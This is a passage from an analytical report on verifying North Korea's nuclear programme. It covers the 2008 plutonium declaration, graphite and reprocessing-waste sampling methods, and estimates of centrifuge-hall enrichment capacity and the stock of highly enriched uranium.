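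North Korea reprocessed the fuel rods in 2003, so the waste and the reactor's graphite are the main remaining physical evidence of what happened in 1989.

### The 2008 declaration

North Korea made a new declaration on 26 June 2008, during the six-party talks. The 60-page document was confidential. One press report put the declared plutonium at 37 kilograms, while Global Security Newswire put it at 30.8. North Korean officials repeated the lower figure to an American visitor in January 2009 and said they had "weaponized" the material.

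The higher figure may include some or all of the plutonium in the last load of fuel, which North Korea had not yet reprocessed, although the press reports do not say so. That fuel held an estimated seven or eight kilograms of plutonium, and the two figures differ by about six kilograms. Both figures are below the US intelligence estimate of up to 50 kilograms of plutonium before the 2006 test.

In May 2008 North Korea had also handed over about 19,000 pages of operating records for the reactor and the reprocessing plant, going back to 1986. Nikitin reports that they covered all three of the country's reprocessing campaigns. Three campaigns would fit those of 2003 and 2005 plus a single earlier one in 1990. But in 1992 the IAEA's samples had contradicted North Korea's claim that the 1990 campaign was its only one up to then.

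Records alone could not have settled the matter. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, had warned that people who knew a plant well could invent an internally consistent operating history. One of his examples was a reactor whose false records showed it had never been refueled. Inspectors can examine the paper and ink to check a document's age, but a record of the right age may still contain false figures.

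American personnel found traces of HEU on the pages themselves, according to press reports that Nikitin cites. North Korea denied having an enrichment program at the time, and its declaration covered only plutonium. The traces suggest that the paper, or someone who handled it, had been near HEU, but they do not show how much there was or who had made it. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf had written that the engineer A. Q. Khan sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, and used centrifuges could have carried the particles.

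The talks then failed over sampling. North Korea rejected the first American proposals for verification. In October 2008, US officials announced a verification agreement with North Korea, and Washington removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But the agreement was only verbal, and North Korea later denied having accepted sampling at nuclear sites. The six governments met in December without agreeing on how to verify the declaration, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors.

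### Measuring the reactor's graphite

Inspectors could have checked the declared total against samples of the reactor's graphite. Operators replace the fuel every few years, but the graphite blocks around it normally stay in place for the reactor's lifetime. Neutrons from the fuel pass through the graphite and transform some of its impurities. The more neutrons have passed through a block, the more plutonium has formed in the fuel nearby.

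Fetter proposed measuring the long-lived radioactive atoms that this process creates. He preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59, and expected an accuracy of about 10 percent. Carbon-14 is less suitable because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well as carbon, and a nitrogen content of only eight parts per million would produce as much carbon-14 as the graphite's own carbon.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method, which compares two isotopes of the same element. Boron works well for a reactor with relatively little total neutron exposure, such as the one at Yongbyon. Natural boron is about 20 percent boron-10, which absorbs neutrons readily, and 80 percent boron-11, which hardly absorbs them. Inspectors do not need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because the starting ratio is the same for any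 amount.

Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK’s Plutonium-Production Declaration*, simulated the method for the 5 MWe reactor. A Korean laboratory calculated the ratios of boron-10 to boron-11 that inspectors would find at 200 points in a quarter of the core. The ratio is about 0.25 in natural boron. Along one simulated channel, it fell to about 0.05 near the ends and 0.003 in the middle. Kang converted the ratio at each point into plutonium, fitted a smooth surface through the results and added up a total of 42.84 kilograms, compared with 42.39 in the model that had produced the ratios.

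That 1.1 percent difference shows that 200 samples are enough to map the core, but not how accurate a real inspection would be, because the simulated samples had no measurement error and Kang knew the reactor's design. Researchers have also tried the method on graphite from real reactors at Hanford in Washington State and Trawsfynydd in Wales.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt compared several pairs of isotopes to find the ones least sensitive to measurement error. A good pair is one whose ratio is still changing quickly at the end of the reactor's history, because a small error in the ratio then causes only a small error in the plutonium. They list these errors for a total of 77 kilograms:

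| Isotopes measured | 0.1% error in the ratio | 1% error | 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron-11 and boron-10 | 0.06 kg | 0.6 kg | 0.9 kg |
| Dysprosium-163 and dysprosium-164 | 0.13 kg | 1.0 kg | 1.6 kg |
| Samarium-147 and samarium-148 | 0.8 kg | 5.6 kg | 11 kg |

For boron, they also give a simple formula that inspectors could use for a first estimate:

**plutonium in kilograms = 32.0 × ln(boron-11 ÷ boron-10) − 45.0**

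The ratio starts at about 4, where the formula gives roughly zero, and reaches 44.9 at the end of the modeled history, where it gives 77 kilograms. A reading 1 percent too high would add only 0.3 kilograms to the estimate. The table's 0.6 is about the difference between the estimates from a reading 1 percent too high and one 1 percent too low.

These small errors come from the measurement alone. Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, also accounted for uncertainty in the reactor's power, the fuel's burnup and the rates at which different atoms absorb neutrons. If inspectors knew that the average burnup was between 300 and 500 MWd/t, a given boron ratio corresponded to 57 to 62 kilograms of plutonium, an uncertainty of 3.4 percent. If they knew only that it was between 200 and 1,300 MWd/t, the range widened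 to 51 to 62 kilograms, an uncertainty of 8.4 percent.

Burnup matters because graphite samples show neutron exposure, not plutonium production. Plutonium yield falls as burnup rises, so the same neutron exposure corresponds to less plutonium if the fuel stayed in the reactor longer. Operating records would help establish the burnup if inspectors could trust them. Jung and Göttsche left out other uncertainties that earlier research had found important, such as the exact size of the fuel rods and the density of the graphite. Fetter's 10 percent uncertainty therefore remains a sensible expectation for an inspection with poor records.

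A 10 percent error on 77 kilograms is nearly eight kilograms, not much less than the ±9.9 kilograms in de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's calculation from operating dates. Unlike that calculation, an estimate from the graphite would reflect the power the reactor ran at, including any idle months. It would also cover fuel that North Korea secretly removed in 1989, although the total would not show when that fuel had been in the reactor.

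### Analyzing the reprocessing waste

Waste from reprocessing might help inspectors reconstruct the separate loads of fuel, but North Korea may have put the waste from several loads into the same tank. Jung and colleagues used simulated samples to test whether inspectors could still work out each load's burnup and its cooling time, meaning how long ago it had left the reactor.

They assumed one tank with the waste from five full cores, irradiated between 1986 and 2018. A simulated sample gave them eight isotope ratios, for barium, cadmium, europium, gadolinium and samarium, each with an uncertainty of 5 percent. Each core had an unknown burnup and cooling time, which made ten unknowns and only eight measurements, so the ratios alone could not determine the answer. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and calculates which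 values within those ranges best explain the measurements.

Jung and colleagues ran the analysis with three sets of priors. The realistic set came from the published operating dates and burnup estimates, and the wide set extended those ranges. The wrong set used burnup ranges that were too high to include the true values, as might happen if inspectors relied on a false declaration.

| Priors | Result for burnup | Result for cooling time |
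|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Mostly flat, with a peak for the 1986–1994 core and a small one for 2016–2018 | Flat |
| Wide | Clear peaks at the true values for all five cores | Little or no information |
| Wrong | Concentrated at the lower limit, in the direction of the true values | Flat |

A flat result means that the measurements did not favor any value within the starting range. With the realistic priors, the simulated inspectors therefore learned little beyond what they had already assumed. The results with wide priors show that the waste contains information about burnup, but not enough to narrow ranges that are only about 100 MWd/t wide.

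This makes the method better at catching large errors in a declaration than small ones. The wrong priors produced a visible warning and showed the direction of the true value. A state that misreported one core's burnup by less than the width of the realistic range might go undetected. For a 50-tonne core, that range spans four to five kilograms of plutonium, about enough for one bomb.

The cooling times remained unknown in every case. Inspectors could not use these ratios to date the fuel loads, whereas in 1992 the IAEA had used americium to date the separation campaigns.

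The method did better on the unresolved question of whether North Korea replaced the whole core in 1989. Jung and colleagues simulated a five-core history without that replacement and a six-core history with it. They then left each isotope ratio out of the fit in turn and checked which model better predicted it. The analysis favored the correct history both times. They did not test a partial discharge, which is harder to rule out because it would have fitted more easily into a 70-day shutdown.

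The simulation is simpler than real waste would be, because it assumes that North Korea reprocessed every core completely and put all the waste in one tank. If some of the waste went to the undeclared sites that the IAEA tried to inspect in 1993, samples from the main tank would give a misleading history. Jung and colleagues call for testing the method on waste from reactors with known histories, which nobody has yet done.

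### What the samples would miss

Graphite from the 5 MWe reactor would not reveal plutonium made elsewhere, including any from the neighboring ELWR, the grams made in the research reactor, and the output of any reactor that outsiders have not found. Waste samples would reveal that plutonium only if the waste from it had gone into the tank that inspectors sampled. If North Korea had replaced the graphite, the new blocks would also not show earlier production. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume that it has kept the original blocks since 1986.

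Inspectors also cannot tell from the graphite whether the neutrons produced plutonium or tritium. Fetter considered it virtually impossible to distinguish the two from the reactor's structure alone. The problem arises mainly with heavy-water reactors, but if North Korea had made tritium in the 5 MWe reactor, inspectors would overestimate its plutonium.

Even an exact production figure would leave the present stock uncertain. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt start with their production estimate of 77 kilograms of plutonium and subtract 7.7 for reprocessing losses, 6.9 for losses in making metal and 22 for nuclear tests, which leaves 40.4. The graphite could confirm the production estimate but not the deductions, which total almost half of it. To check those, inspectors would need to examine the waste, the workshops and the plutonium itself, including the plutonium in warheads. North Korean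 officials told an American visitor in January 2009 that the warheads would be off limits.

For HEU, the evidence is instead in the tails, the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind in larger amounts than the product. A tonne of tails could come from making either 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade HEU or 220 kilograms of LEU for a reactor. Fetter suggested telling the two cases apart by measuring uranium-234, a rare isotope that centrifuges remove even more effectively than uranium-235. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12 percent higher after HEU production than after LEU production.

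The amount of uranium-234 in natural ore can also vary by more than 10 percent, enough to hide that difference if inspectors do not know which ore the plant used. Sharp's *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* finds that the method works best when inspectors know the ore source, and that estimating the mass of the product is harder than identifying its type. To calculate the total mass, inspectors would need access to all the tails, including those from any enrichment plant North Korea has not disclosed.

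## Working out what a centrifuge plant can produce

Analysts can measure the size of a centrifuge hall from above, but they have to infer how many machines it holds, how much enrichment each can do and whether any are running. Enrichment gives no outward sign of operation comparable to the warm water that the 5 MWe reactor discharges.

### Why a centrifuge hall gives off so little

The gas inside a centrifuge is far below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in instead of letting uranium out. The machines also need little electricity. Modern ones use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so a hall with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year would draw less than 50 kilowatts on average. Even if North Korea's machines used four times as much, the hall would release less than a hundredth of the reactor's 20 megawatts of waste heat.

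The building need not look unusual either. Yongbyon's first centrifuge hall is part of a former fuel rod factory. In 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021), Heinonen dates the start of the conversion to the summer of 2009, when construction began on a new blue-roofed hall, 120 by 15 meters. Other work took place inside existing buildings, and the plant became publicly known only when North Korea showed it to Hecker's party in 2010.

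Heinonen looked for signs that the plant was running. Its cooling units gave off vapor in cold weather, and stains spread across the roof beside them. But operators would probably keep the air clean and the temperature steady even with the machines idle. Snow melting above the stations that feed gas into the cascades was better evidence, because those stations need heat only during enrichment. (Beyond Parallel later found other explanations for melted snow there.)

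The lack of visible traffic at the plant, however, led Heinonen to think it might have made less than its capacity allowed. He calculated that at full capacity, its two halls would need 20 to 30 standard cylinders of uranium hexafluoride a year and would ship out about as many filled with depleted uranium. That should have meant 300 to 400 transfers after 2012, but no image showed one. Nor did any image show the containers needed to replace 200 to 400 worn-out centrifuges a year. But there are long gaps between images, and if North Korea uses a larger type of cylinder, only three to five would arrive each year.

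Analysts at 38 North have also watched for unusual railcars. These used to arrive two or three times a year, possibly carrying chemicals, and stay about four weeks. The analysts took the continuing activity as a sign that the plant had run all winter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *38 North: Signs of Operation at North Korea's Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant*. Yet Heinonen notes that in 2021 the IAEA reported that the plant was not enriching uranium.

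### The work in a kilogram of HEU

Because it is hard to confirm whether the centrifuges are running, most published figures give capacity, meaning what they could produce if they ran all year. The calculation depends on how much separative work it takes to produce a kilogram of HEU.

Enrichment divides a quantity of uranium, the feed, into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of tails with less. The work depends on the three amounts, in kilograms, and on the share of uranium-235 in each, written as x:

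**SWU = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)**

**V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. The formula therefore compares how well separated the uranium is before and after enrichment.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 percent HEU from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails. All the uranium-235 in the feed ends up in either the product or the tails, which fixes the feed at 218.2 kilograms and the tails at 217.2. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU.

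The result changes if the plant strips the tails more or less thoroughly:

| Uranium-235 left in the tails | Natural uranium per kg of HEU | SWU per kg of HEU | HEU a year from 8,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 176 kg | 227 | 35 kg |
| 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 | 41 kg |
| 0.4% | 288 kg | 170 | 47 kg |

A state with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges can get more HEU from the same machines by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, called tails. Satellites cannot detect that choice, and analysts assume different tails concentrations. Heinonen gives the annual output of an 8,000 SWU hall as 47 kilograms of HEU or 2.2 tonnes of 3.5 percent LEU, and both figures match tails with 0.4 percent uranium-235. Lewis and Lair's conversion works out to about 215 SWU per kilogram of HEU, which corresponds to tails of 0.23 percent and would give 37 kilograms from the same hall.

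With tails of 0.3 percent, enriching natural uranium to 3.5 percent takes about 72 percent of the SWU needed to reach 90 percent. A hall that makes only reactor fuel is therefore doing most of the enrichment work needed to make HEU.

### What Hecker's party saw in 2010

Hecker estimated that the hall held about 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. His hosts said their total capacity was 8,000 SWU a year, or about 4 SWU each. With tails of 0.3 percent, that is enough to produce 41 kilograms of HEU a year, close to Hecker's own estimate of up to 40. The hall could instead make up to two tonnes of LEU a year, half a load for the ELWR. The hosts said it was making LEU and described the plant as "operational". Heinonen, who considers North Korean engineers precise in their wording, thinks this may mean only that the plant was ready to run.

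Hecker could judge the number of machines by eye, but the output per machine was harder to judge because it depends on the rotor, which spins inside a closed casing. An engineer told the visitors that the rotors were maraging steel, a very strong alloy. That fits an output of 4 SWU per machine, but both the rotor material and the output figure came from the hosts. In 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), Hecker and Robert Carlin, a former State Department intelligence official, write that they have no independent confirmation of the design or the rotor material.

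Bistline, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment*, give a formula for a centrifuge's output:

**SWU per year = (rotor speed² × rotor length ÷ 33,000) × efficiency**

The speed is the rotor wall's speed in meters per second, the length is in meters, and the efficiency accounts for the gap between a real machine and an ideal one. Speed matters most because the formula squares it. The strength of the rotor material limits the speed, since a rotor that spins too fast breaks apart.

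The table gives the formula's results for a one-meter rotor, using Bistline and colleagues' most likely values. The low end of each range uses their lowest speed and efficiency, and the high end uses their highest.

| Rotor material | Wall speed | Efficiency | SWU a year per meter of rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum alloy | 333 m/s | 14.5% | 0.5 (0.2–1.3) |
| Maraging steel, weaker grade | 390 m/s | 40% | 1.8 (0.8–3.5) |
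| Maraging steel, stronger grade | 480 m/s | 60% | 4.2 (1.6–6.3) |

The result for the stronger steel is close to the 4 SWU that the North Koreans claimed. This does not confirm their claim, because Bistline and colleagues took their most likely values from North Korean statements about performance.

With one-meter rotors of the weaker steel, the 2,000 machines would make about 19 kilograms of HEU a year. If North Korea had to use aluminum, as Iran did at the time, Carlin and Hecker say the estimates would be four times too high, so the hall would make only about 10 kilograms. The same error would affect the estimates for every other plant, since analysts assume about 4 SWU for those too.

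### What the state photographs added

Until September 2024, analysts had to guess how North Korea had filled the halls that no outsider had entered. For the second hall at Yongbyon, Heinonen used an image from June 2013 that showed the concrete floor before the roof went on. The main section was 93 meters long and 15 meters wide. Assuming that cascades took up 80 meters of the length, he calculated that six cascades of 330 machines each would fit, about as many machines as in the first hall.

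State media then published photographs of Kim touring one enrichment hall in September 2024 and another in January 2025. Lewis and Lair place the first hall at Kangson, which other specialists disputed, and the second at Yongbyon. They concluded from the photographs that North Korea had packed centrifuges more tightly into its newer halls. They estimated that Yongbyon's second hall held 2,624 machines, about a third more than Heinonen had estimated. They counted 3,936 at Kangson, where the RAND Corporation and the Asan Institute had earlier assumed 8,000.

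The photographs also showed the machines, which specialists interpreted differently. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) judged those in the September images to be more advanced in design than the ones Hecker had seen. Carlin and Hecker noticed many more small pipes, probably for cooling the rotors, and suggested that North Korea might have switched to composite rotors that spin faster. They expected only a modest gain, because the machines were not longer than the earlier ones and Iran had reportedly struggled to get more out of composite rotors. VERTIC found the casings consistent with Hecker's 2010 description and assumed 3.7 to 4.7 SWU per machine. Under Bistline and colleagues' formula, a rotor spinning 10 percent faster would do 21 percent more work at the same efficiency, raising a machine's output from 4 SWU to 4.8, just above VERTIC's range.

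A photograph of a cascade isn't enough to determine what the cascade produces. VERTIC thought the visible cascades resembled known designs for producing LEU, but North Korea could still make HEU by passing the enriched gas through such cascades again or through other cascades not shown in the photographs.

### From floor area to kilograms

Lewis and Lair's method is easiest to follow for Yongbyon's second hall:

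1. The floor covers about 1,302 square meters.
2. Eight cascades fit side by side across the width. The total is 16, so there must be two sets end to end.
3. Each cascade has 164 machines, which makes 2,624.
4. At 4 SWU each, the machines can do 10,496 SWU a year.
5. At about 215 SWU per kilogram, that is 49 kilograms of HEU a year.

In June 2025 Lewis and Lair applied the method to every plant they knew of:

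| Hall | Completed | Floor (m²) | Cascades | Machines | SWU a year | HEU (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2003 | 2,604 | 24 | 3,936 | 15,744 | 73 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 1,116 | 12 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 1,302 | 16 | 2,624 | 10,496 | 49 |
| Yongbyon, annex | 2022 | 1,100 | 12 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 1,200 | 12 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 |
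| Total | | | 76 | 12,464 | 49,856 | 232 |

Floor area gives only a rough estimate of the number of machines, because spacing differs between halls. Kangson's main hall has about 0.7 square meters of floor per machine, and Yongbyon's second hall has about 0.5. An analyst who applied one hall's spacing to the other would overcount Kangson's machines by about a third or undercount Yongbyon's by about a quarter.

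A finished building may also add no capacity for a long time. Grossi told the IAEA's board in June 2024 that Kangson's annex looked finished from outside after about three months of work, according to The Asia Business Daily. The agency saw no signs of enrichment there until January 2026, so for much of 2025 the working total, on Lewis and Lair's figures, was closer to 195 kilograms than 232.

Other estimates from about the same time are similar. NK News reports that the Institute for Science and International Security studied the photographs and estimated capacity at about 180 kilograms a year, rising to between 215 and 230 once Kangson's annex was fully running. South Korean intelligence estimated 10,000 to 12,000 machines and 200 to 240 kilograms, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea's newly unveiled HEU facility*.

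The South Korean figures work out to 20 grams of HEU per machine per year, Lewis and Lair's to 19, and Hecker's 2010 estimate to 20. This agreement is expected if all three assume about 4 SWU per machine.

Bistline and colleagues based their estimate on materials rather than building measurements. They asked specialists at Stanford how much North Korea could have bought or made of seven critical items, including bearings, magnets and both grades of steel. They then simulated 10,000 possible sets of stockpiles and calculated the largest enrichment capacity each would allow. The most likely result for 2014 was about 35,000 SWU a year, close to the total of 34,112 for the halls that Lewis and Lair date to 2013 or earlier. The match may be partly luck, because Bistline and colleagues offered their result only as an illustration of the method, and its wide spread included a chance of no capacity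 at all. Still, the result suggests that North Korea could have obtained enough materials for the number of machines on Lewis and Lair's list.

### Testing the method on Yongbyon's new building

The second plant at Yongbyon gave the method a test. In June 2025, when the building was still an empty shell as far as anyone outside could tell, Lewis and Lair measured its central hall at about 95 by 24 meters. They considered three ways of spacing the cascades:

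| Cascades | Machines | SWU a year | HEU (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3,936 | 15,744 | 73 |
| 28 | 4,592 | 18,368 | 85 |
| 32 | 5,248 | 20,992 | 98 |

They called the densest arrangement a worst case. All three scenarios, however, put centrifuges on only one floor.

According to The Independent, 38 North described the building in late 2025 as having two stories, but it was still unclear what was upstairs. The same report put the central hall at roughly 120 by 47 meters, well over twice the area Lewis and Lair had measured, probably because the figure included the offices and support rooms around the hall. At North Korea's usual spacing, a hall of that size would hold 8,000 to 11,000 machines on a single floor.

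Official photographs of Kim's visit to the plant in June 2026 showed narrow aisles between dense rows of silver tubes and pipes, according to PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons*. They also showed cascades on both floors. VERTIC reconstructed the layout and counted 28 cascades with about 9,184 machines, which could make around 160 kilograms of HEU a year if fully operational, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. That is more than one and a half times Lewis and Lair's worst case. But 38 North cites an expert who also counted 28 cascades and estimated only about 4,600 machines.

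The two totals differ only because of cascade size. VERTIC's total works out at 328 machines per cascade, and the lower one at half that, 164.

Specialists have described the same machines both ways before. Hecker's party reported six cascades of about 330 machines in Yongbyon's first hall, while Lewis and Lair list 12 of 164. Both counts give about 2,000 machines. Lewis and Lair's middle scenario for the new building has 14 cascades side by side and two such sets end to end. A row the full length of the hall would then contain two of their cascades, or 328 machines. Fourteen such rows on each of two floors would make 28 rows and 9,184 machines, which is VERTIC's count. The lower figure comes from counting 28 rows but assigning only 164 machines to each.

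The floor space fits VERTIC's higher machine count better. Two floors of the size Lewis and Lair give would cover 4,560 square meters. With 9,184 machines, each would have 0.5 square meters, the same as in Yongbyon's second hall. With 4,600, each would have one square meter, which would make this the most loosely packed known hall and reverse the trend toward tighter spacing. The lower count could still be right if the upper floor is much smaller than the lower one or North Korea has left part of it empty.

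Kim's own account offers weaker support. During the visit he said that capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled in the five years to 2025. On Lewis and Lair's figures, enrichment capacity was 34,112 SWU in 2021. With the two later annexes included, a new plant with 4,592 machines would bring it to exactly twice that, and one with 9,184 machines to two and a half times. But Kim had reason to exaggerate and may also have been counting plutonium.

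38 North pairs the lower count of 4,600 machines with another expert's estimate that the cascades could make 100 to 200 kilograms of HEU a year. The two are hard to reconcile because, at 215 SWU per kilogram, each machine would have to do 4.7 to 9.3 SWU a year, more than the usual assumption of 4. With 9,184 machines, each would have to do 2.3 to 4.7 SWU a year, a range that includes the usual assumption.

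According to Arms Control Today, state media said the new plant uses "more sophisticated technologies". If its centrifuges are better than the older ones, even VERTIC's figure could be too low.

### The new national total

VERTIC estimates that North Korea's older plants can produce 215 kilograms of HEU a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet*. The new plant would therefore raise the country's capacity by about 75 percent, to 375 kilograms. That total corresponds to 90,900 SWU of separative work a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

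Little of the uncertainty comes from the machine counts for the older halls. Adding VERTIC's 9,184 machines to the 12,464 on Lewis and Lair's list gives 21,648. At 4.2 SWU each, the middle of VERTIC's range, they would produce almost exactly 90,900 SWU. VERTIC therefore seems to count about as many machines in the older plants as Lewis and Lair do, and to assume that each does slightly more separative work.

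VERTIC still estimates less HEU for those plants, 215 kilograms compared with 232, because it converts SWU to HEU more cautiously. Dividing 90,900 SWU by 375 kilograms gives 242 SWU per kilogram, which is more than the formula requires even with tails of 0.2 percent, so VERTIC may have allowed for inefficient cascades.

The table shows how much each choice matters for the new plant alone, in kilograms of HEU a year:

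| Assumptions | 4,592 machines | 9,184 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Lair's: 4 SWU per machine, 215 SWU per kg | 85 | 171 |
| VERTIC's apparent values: 4.2 SWU per machine, 242 SWU per kg | 80 | 159 |
| Aluminum rotors: 1 SWU per machine, 215 SWU per kg | 21 | 43 |

Choosing between Lewis and Lair's conversion and VERTIC's changes the estimate by about 7 percent, far less than the number of machines or the rotor material does. The plant may make less HEU than estimated because, as 38 North points out, some of its capacity could go to fuel for the ELWR or, in future, for a nuclear-powered submarine.

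### What the IAEA found in 2026

The IAEA gives no figure for the plant's output. It reported on 28 August 2026 that the building could hold up to 28 of the cascades shown in the state photographs, but it could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade has, how well they perform or how much they operate, according to Financial News (2026). The count of 28 therefore isn't enough to choose between the two totals.

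After workers finished the new building's exterior in May 2025, power supplies, emergency generators and cooling equipment appeared, and in early 2026 part of the cooling system showed signs of running, according to *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea*. The plant needs cooling before it can enrich uranium, but Heinonen's caution about air conditioning at the older plant applies here too. The IAEA also judged that the original Yongbyon plant had kept operating.

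AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that Grossi announced the further extension to that original plant in November without giving its dimensions or purpose. If it is for centrifuges, then at North Korea's usual spacing and 4 SWU per machine, every 100 square meters of hall would add about three or four kilograms of HEU a year. It might also hold workshops, cooling equipment or the stations that feed gas to the cascades.

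The extension also might not enrich any uranium soon. Its exterior was complete by late October 2026. Kangson's annex took about 19 months to go from that stage to the first signs of operation, and at Yongbyon's second plant about a year passed before Kim walked among the centrifuges. Based on those timetables, the extension would begin to add capacity between late 2027 and mid-2028.

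## From plant capacity to a stock of highly enriched uranium

To turn a yearly capacity into a stock, analysts have to decide when each hall started, how steadily it ran and what its output was for. Satellite images date the buildings fairly well but do not show when the centrifuges inside started running.

### A running total

The simplest calculation assumes that every hall ran at full capacity from the January after its completion and made nothing but weapons material. With Lewis and Lair's dates and capacities, that gives about 2.9 tonnes of HEU by the end of 2025:

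| Hall | Full years to the end of 2025 | HEU (kg a year) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 22 | 73 | 1,606 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 15 | 37 | 555 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 12 | 49 | 588 |
| Yongbyon, annex | 3 | 37 | 111 |
| Total | | | 2,860 |

The table leaves out Kangson's annex, which showed no sign of operation until January 2026. More than half of the total comes from one hall that no outsider has entered.

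Full-time operation is a reasonable starting point, since Hecker told 38 North that centrifuges "pretty much operate 24/7". But Albright (2015), in *North Korean Plutonium and Weapon-Grade Uranium Inventories*, reports that North Korean officials admitted to start-up problems at the Yongbyon plant in late 2011 and blamed defects and inexperience. The IAEA found the plant idle in 2021. Albright also assumed that a centrifuge in a cascade does only 50 to 80 percent of the work it can do alone.

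Reactor fuel also uses enrichment capacity. Enriching the uranium for one four-tonne ELWR core takes about as much separative work as producing 90 kilograms of HEU. After that, the amount needed each year depends on how North Korea runs the reactor. Park and Glaser's figures correspond to 33 to 50 kilograms of HEU a year if it generates electricity, and about 120 kilograms a year if it makes both tritium and weapons-grade plutonium. The higher figure is roughly half of what the older plants can produce.

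Nuclear tests affect the estimate less. Park (2023) deducts 50 kilograms of HEU for them, and the inventories in Laderman's *Fissile Material and Nuclear Force Structure in North Korea* (2024) imply between 20 and 60 kilograms. Laderman deducts more, 10 percent of the stock, for weapon-making losses, experiments and material held in reserve.

Starting from 2,860 kilograms, each change below has this effect on its own:

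| Change in assumption | Effect on the total (kg) |
|---|---|
| Kangson's main hall starts in 2011 instead of 2004 | −511 |
| All halls run 80 percent of the time | −572 |
| Plants make two ELWR cores | About −180 |
| Weapon-making and reserves take 10 percent | −286 |
| Tests use some HEU | −20 to −60 |
| Rotors are of weaker steel, at 1.8 SWU per machine | −1,573 |
| An unknown hall like Yongbyon's first runs for ten years | +370 |

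The simple calculation gives close to the maximum for the known halls, unless their centrifuges perform better than analysts think. An undiscovered plant would add to the total.

### The dispute over Kangson

The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* made the location of Kangson public in July 2018. Some of the evidence was circumstantial. Lewis pointed to nearby buildings that could house scientists and support staff. His team also reviewed propaganda footage of Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un inspecting important sites in the area, and Kangson was the only large facility that never appeared.

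The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) released its own information about the plant, which it called Kangsong. It complained that a later Washington Post story wrongly put the site underground and left out intelligence agencies' remaining doubts.

Heinonen rejected the identification of Kangson as an enrichment plant in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), arguing that the site lacked the supporting infrastructure such a plant would need. He still thought North Korea might well have a second plant, and the article's annex, *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020), allowed for one at an unidentified site. Hecker was not convinced by the Kangson identification either, but he was sure there was at least one plant besides Yongbyon, because the engineers who built the Yongbyon hall so quickly must have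 gained their experience somewhere.

The argument was therefore about the second plant's location, which also affects estimates of its age. One scenario in Laderman, based on Hecker's work, has a pilot plant of 660 machines and a larger secret plant built in 2013 and 2014. If that secret plant is Kangson's main hall, running since 2004, it would have had ten more years to produce HEU. At 73 kilograms a year, it would have produced an additional 730 kilograms, more than the low end of Hecker's estimate for the whole stock in 2020.

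The September 2024 photographs showed a hall full of cascades, but North Korea did not say where it was. The IAEA's statements did more to identify Kangson as an enrichment plant. In June 2025 Grossi compared the new building at Yongbyon to "the Kangson enrichment plant", according to Beyond Parallel. A year later state media photographed centrifuges inside a hall that matched the new building. Analysts had suspected the new building partly because it looked like Kangson, so the discovery that it was an enrichment plant strengthened the case for Kangson too. Arms Control Today reports that Grossi has since referred to the "ongoing operation of enrichment facilities at Kangson and Yongbyon".

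The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, was still cautious in a paper that cites IAEA findings from November 2024, placing enrichment at Yongbyon "and possibly at Kangson". The International Panel on Fissile Materials is even more cautious. Its country page estimates the HEU stock but also states that there is no firm evidence North Korea has produced any. That wording may be out of date, although the state photographs do not establish what the cascades produce.

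### How early could Kangson have started?

Neither the photographs nor the IAEA's statements show when Kangson got its first centrifuges. Lewis and Lair date the hall to 2003, and filling it with 3,936 working centrifuges by January 2004 would have been remarkably fast.

By Heinonen's rule of thumb, engineers in a new centrifuge program test single machines in the first year, small cascades in the second and full-size cascades in the third. In the fourth and fifth years they build up a demonstration plant of 1,000 to 2,000 machines. Accounts of when Pakistan delivered its starter kit of about two dozen centrifuges range from the late 1990s to 2002, and Heinonen concludes that North Korea could have had a demonstration plant in 2005 at the earliest.

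If Kangson held 2,000 machines from 2006 and was full from 2009, it would have produced about 1,350 kilograms by the end of 2025, 250 kilograms less than in the simple calculation. This gradual start seems more plausible than a full hall in 2004, but the estimate still depends on the building having held centrifuges from early on.

### Checking against purchases

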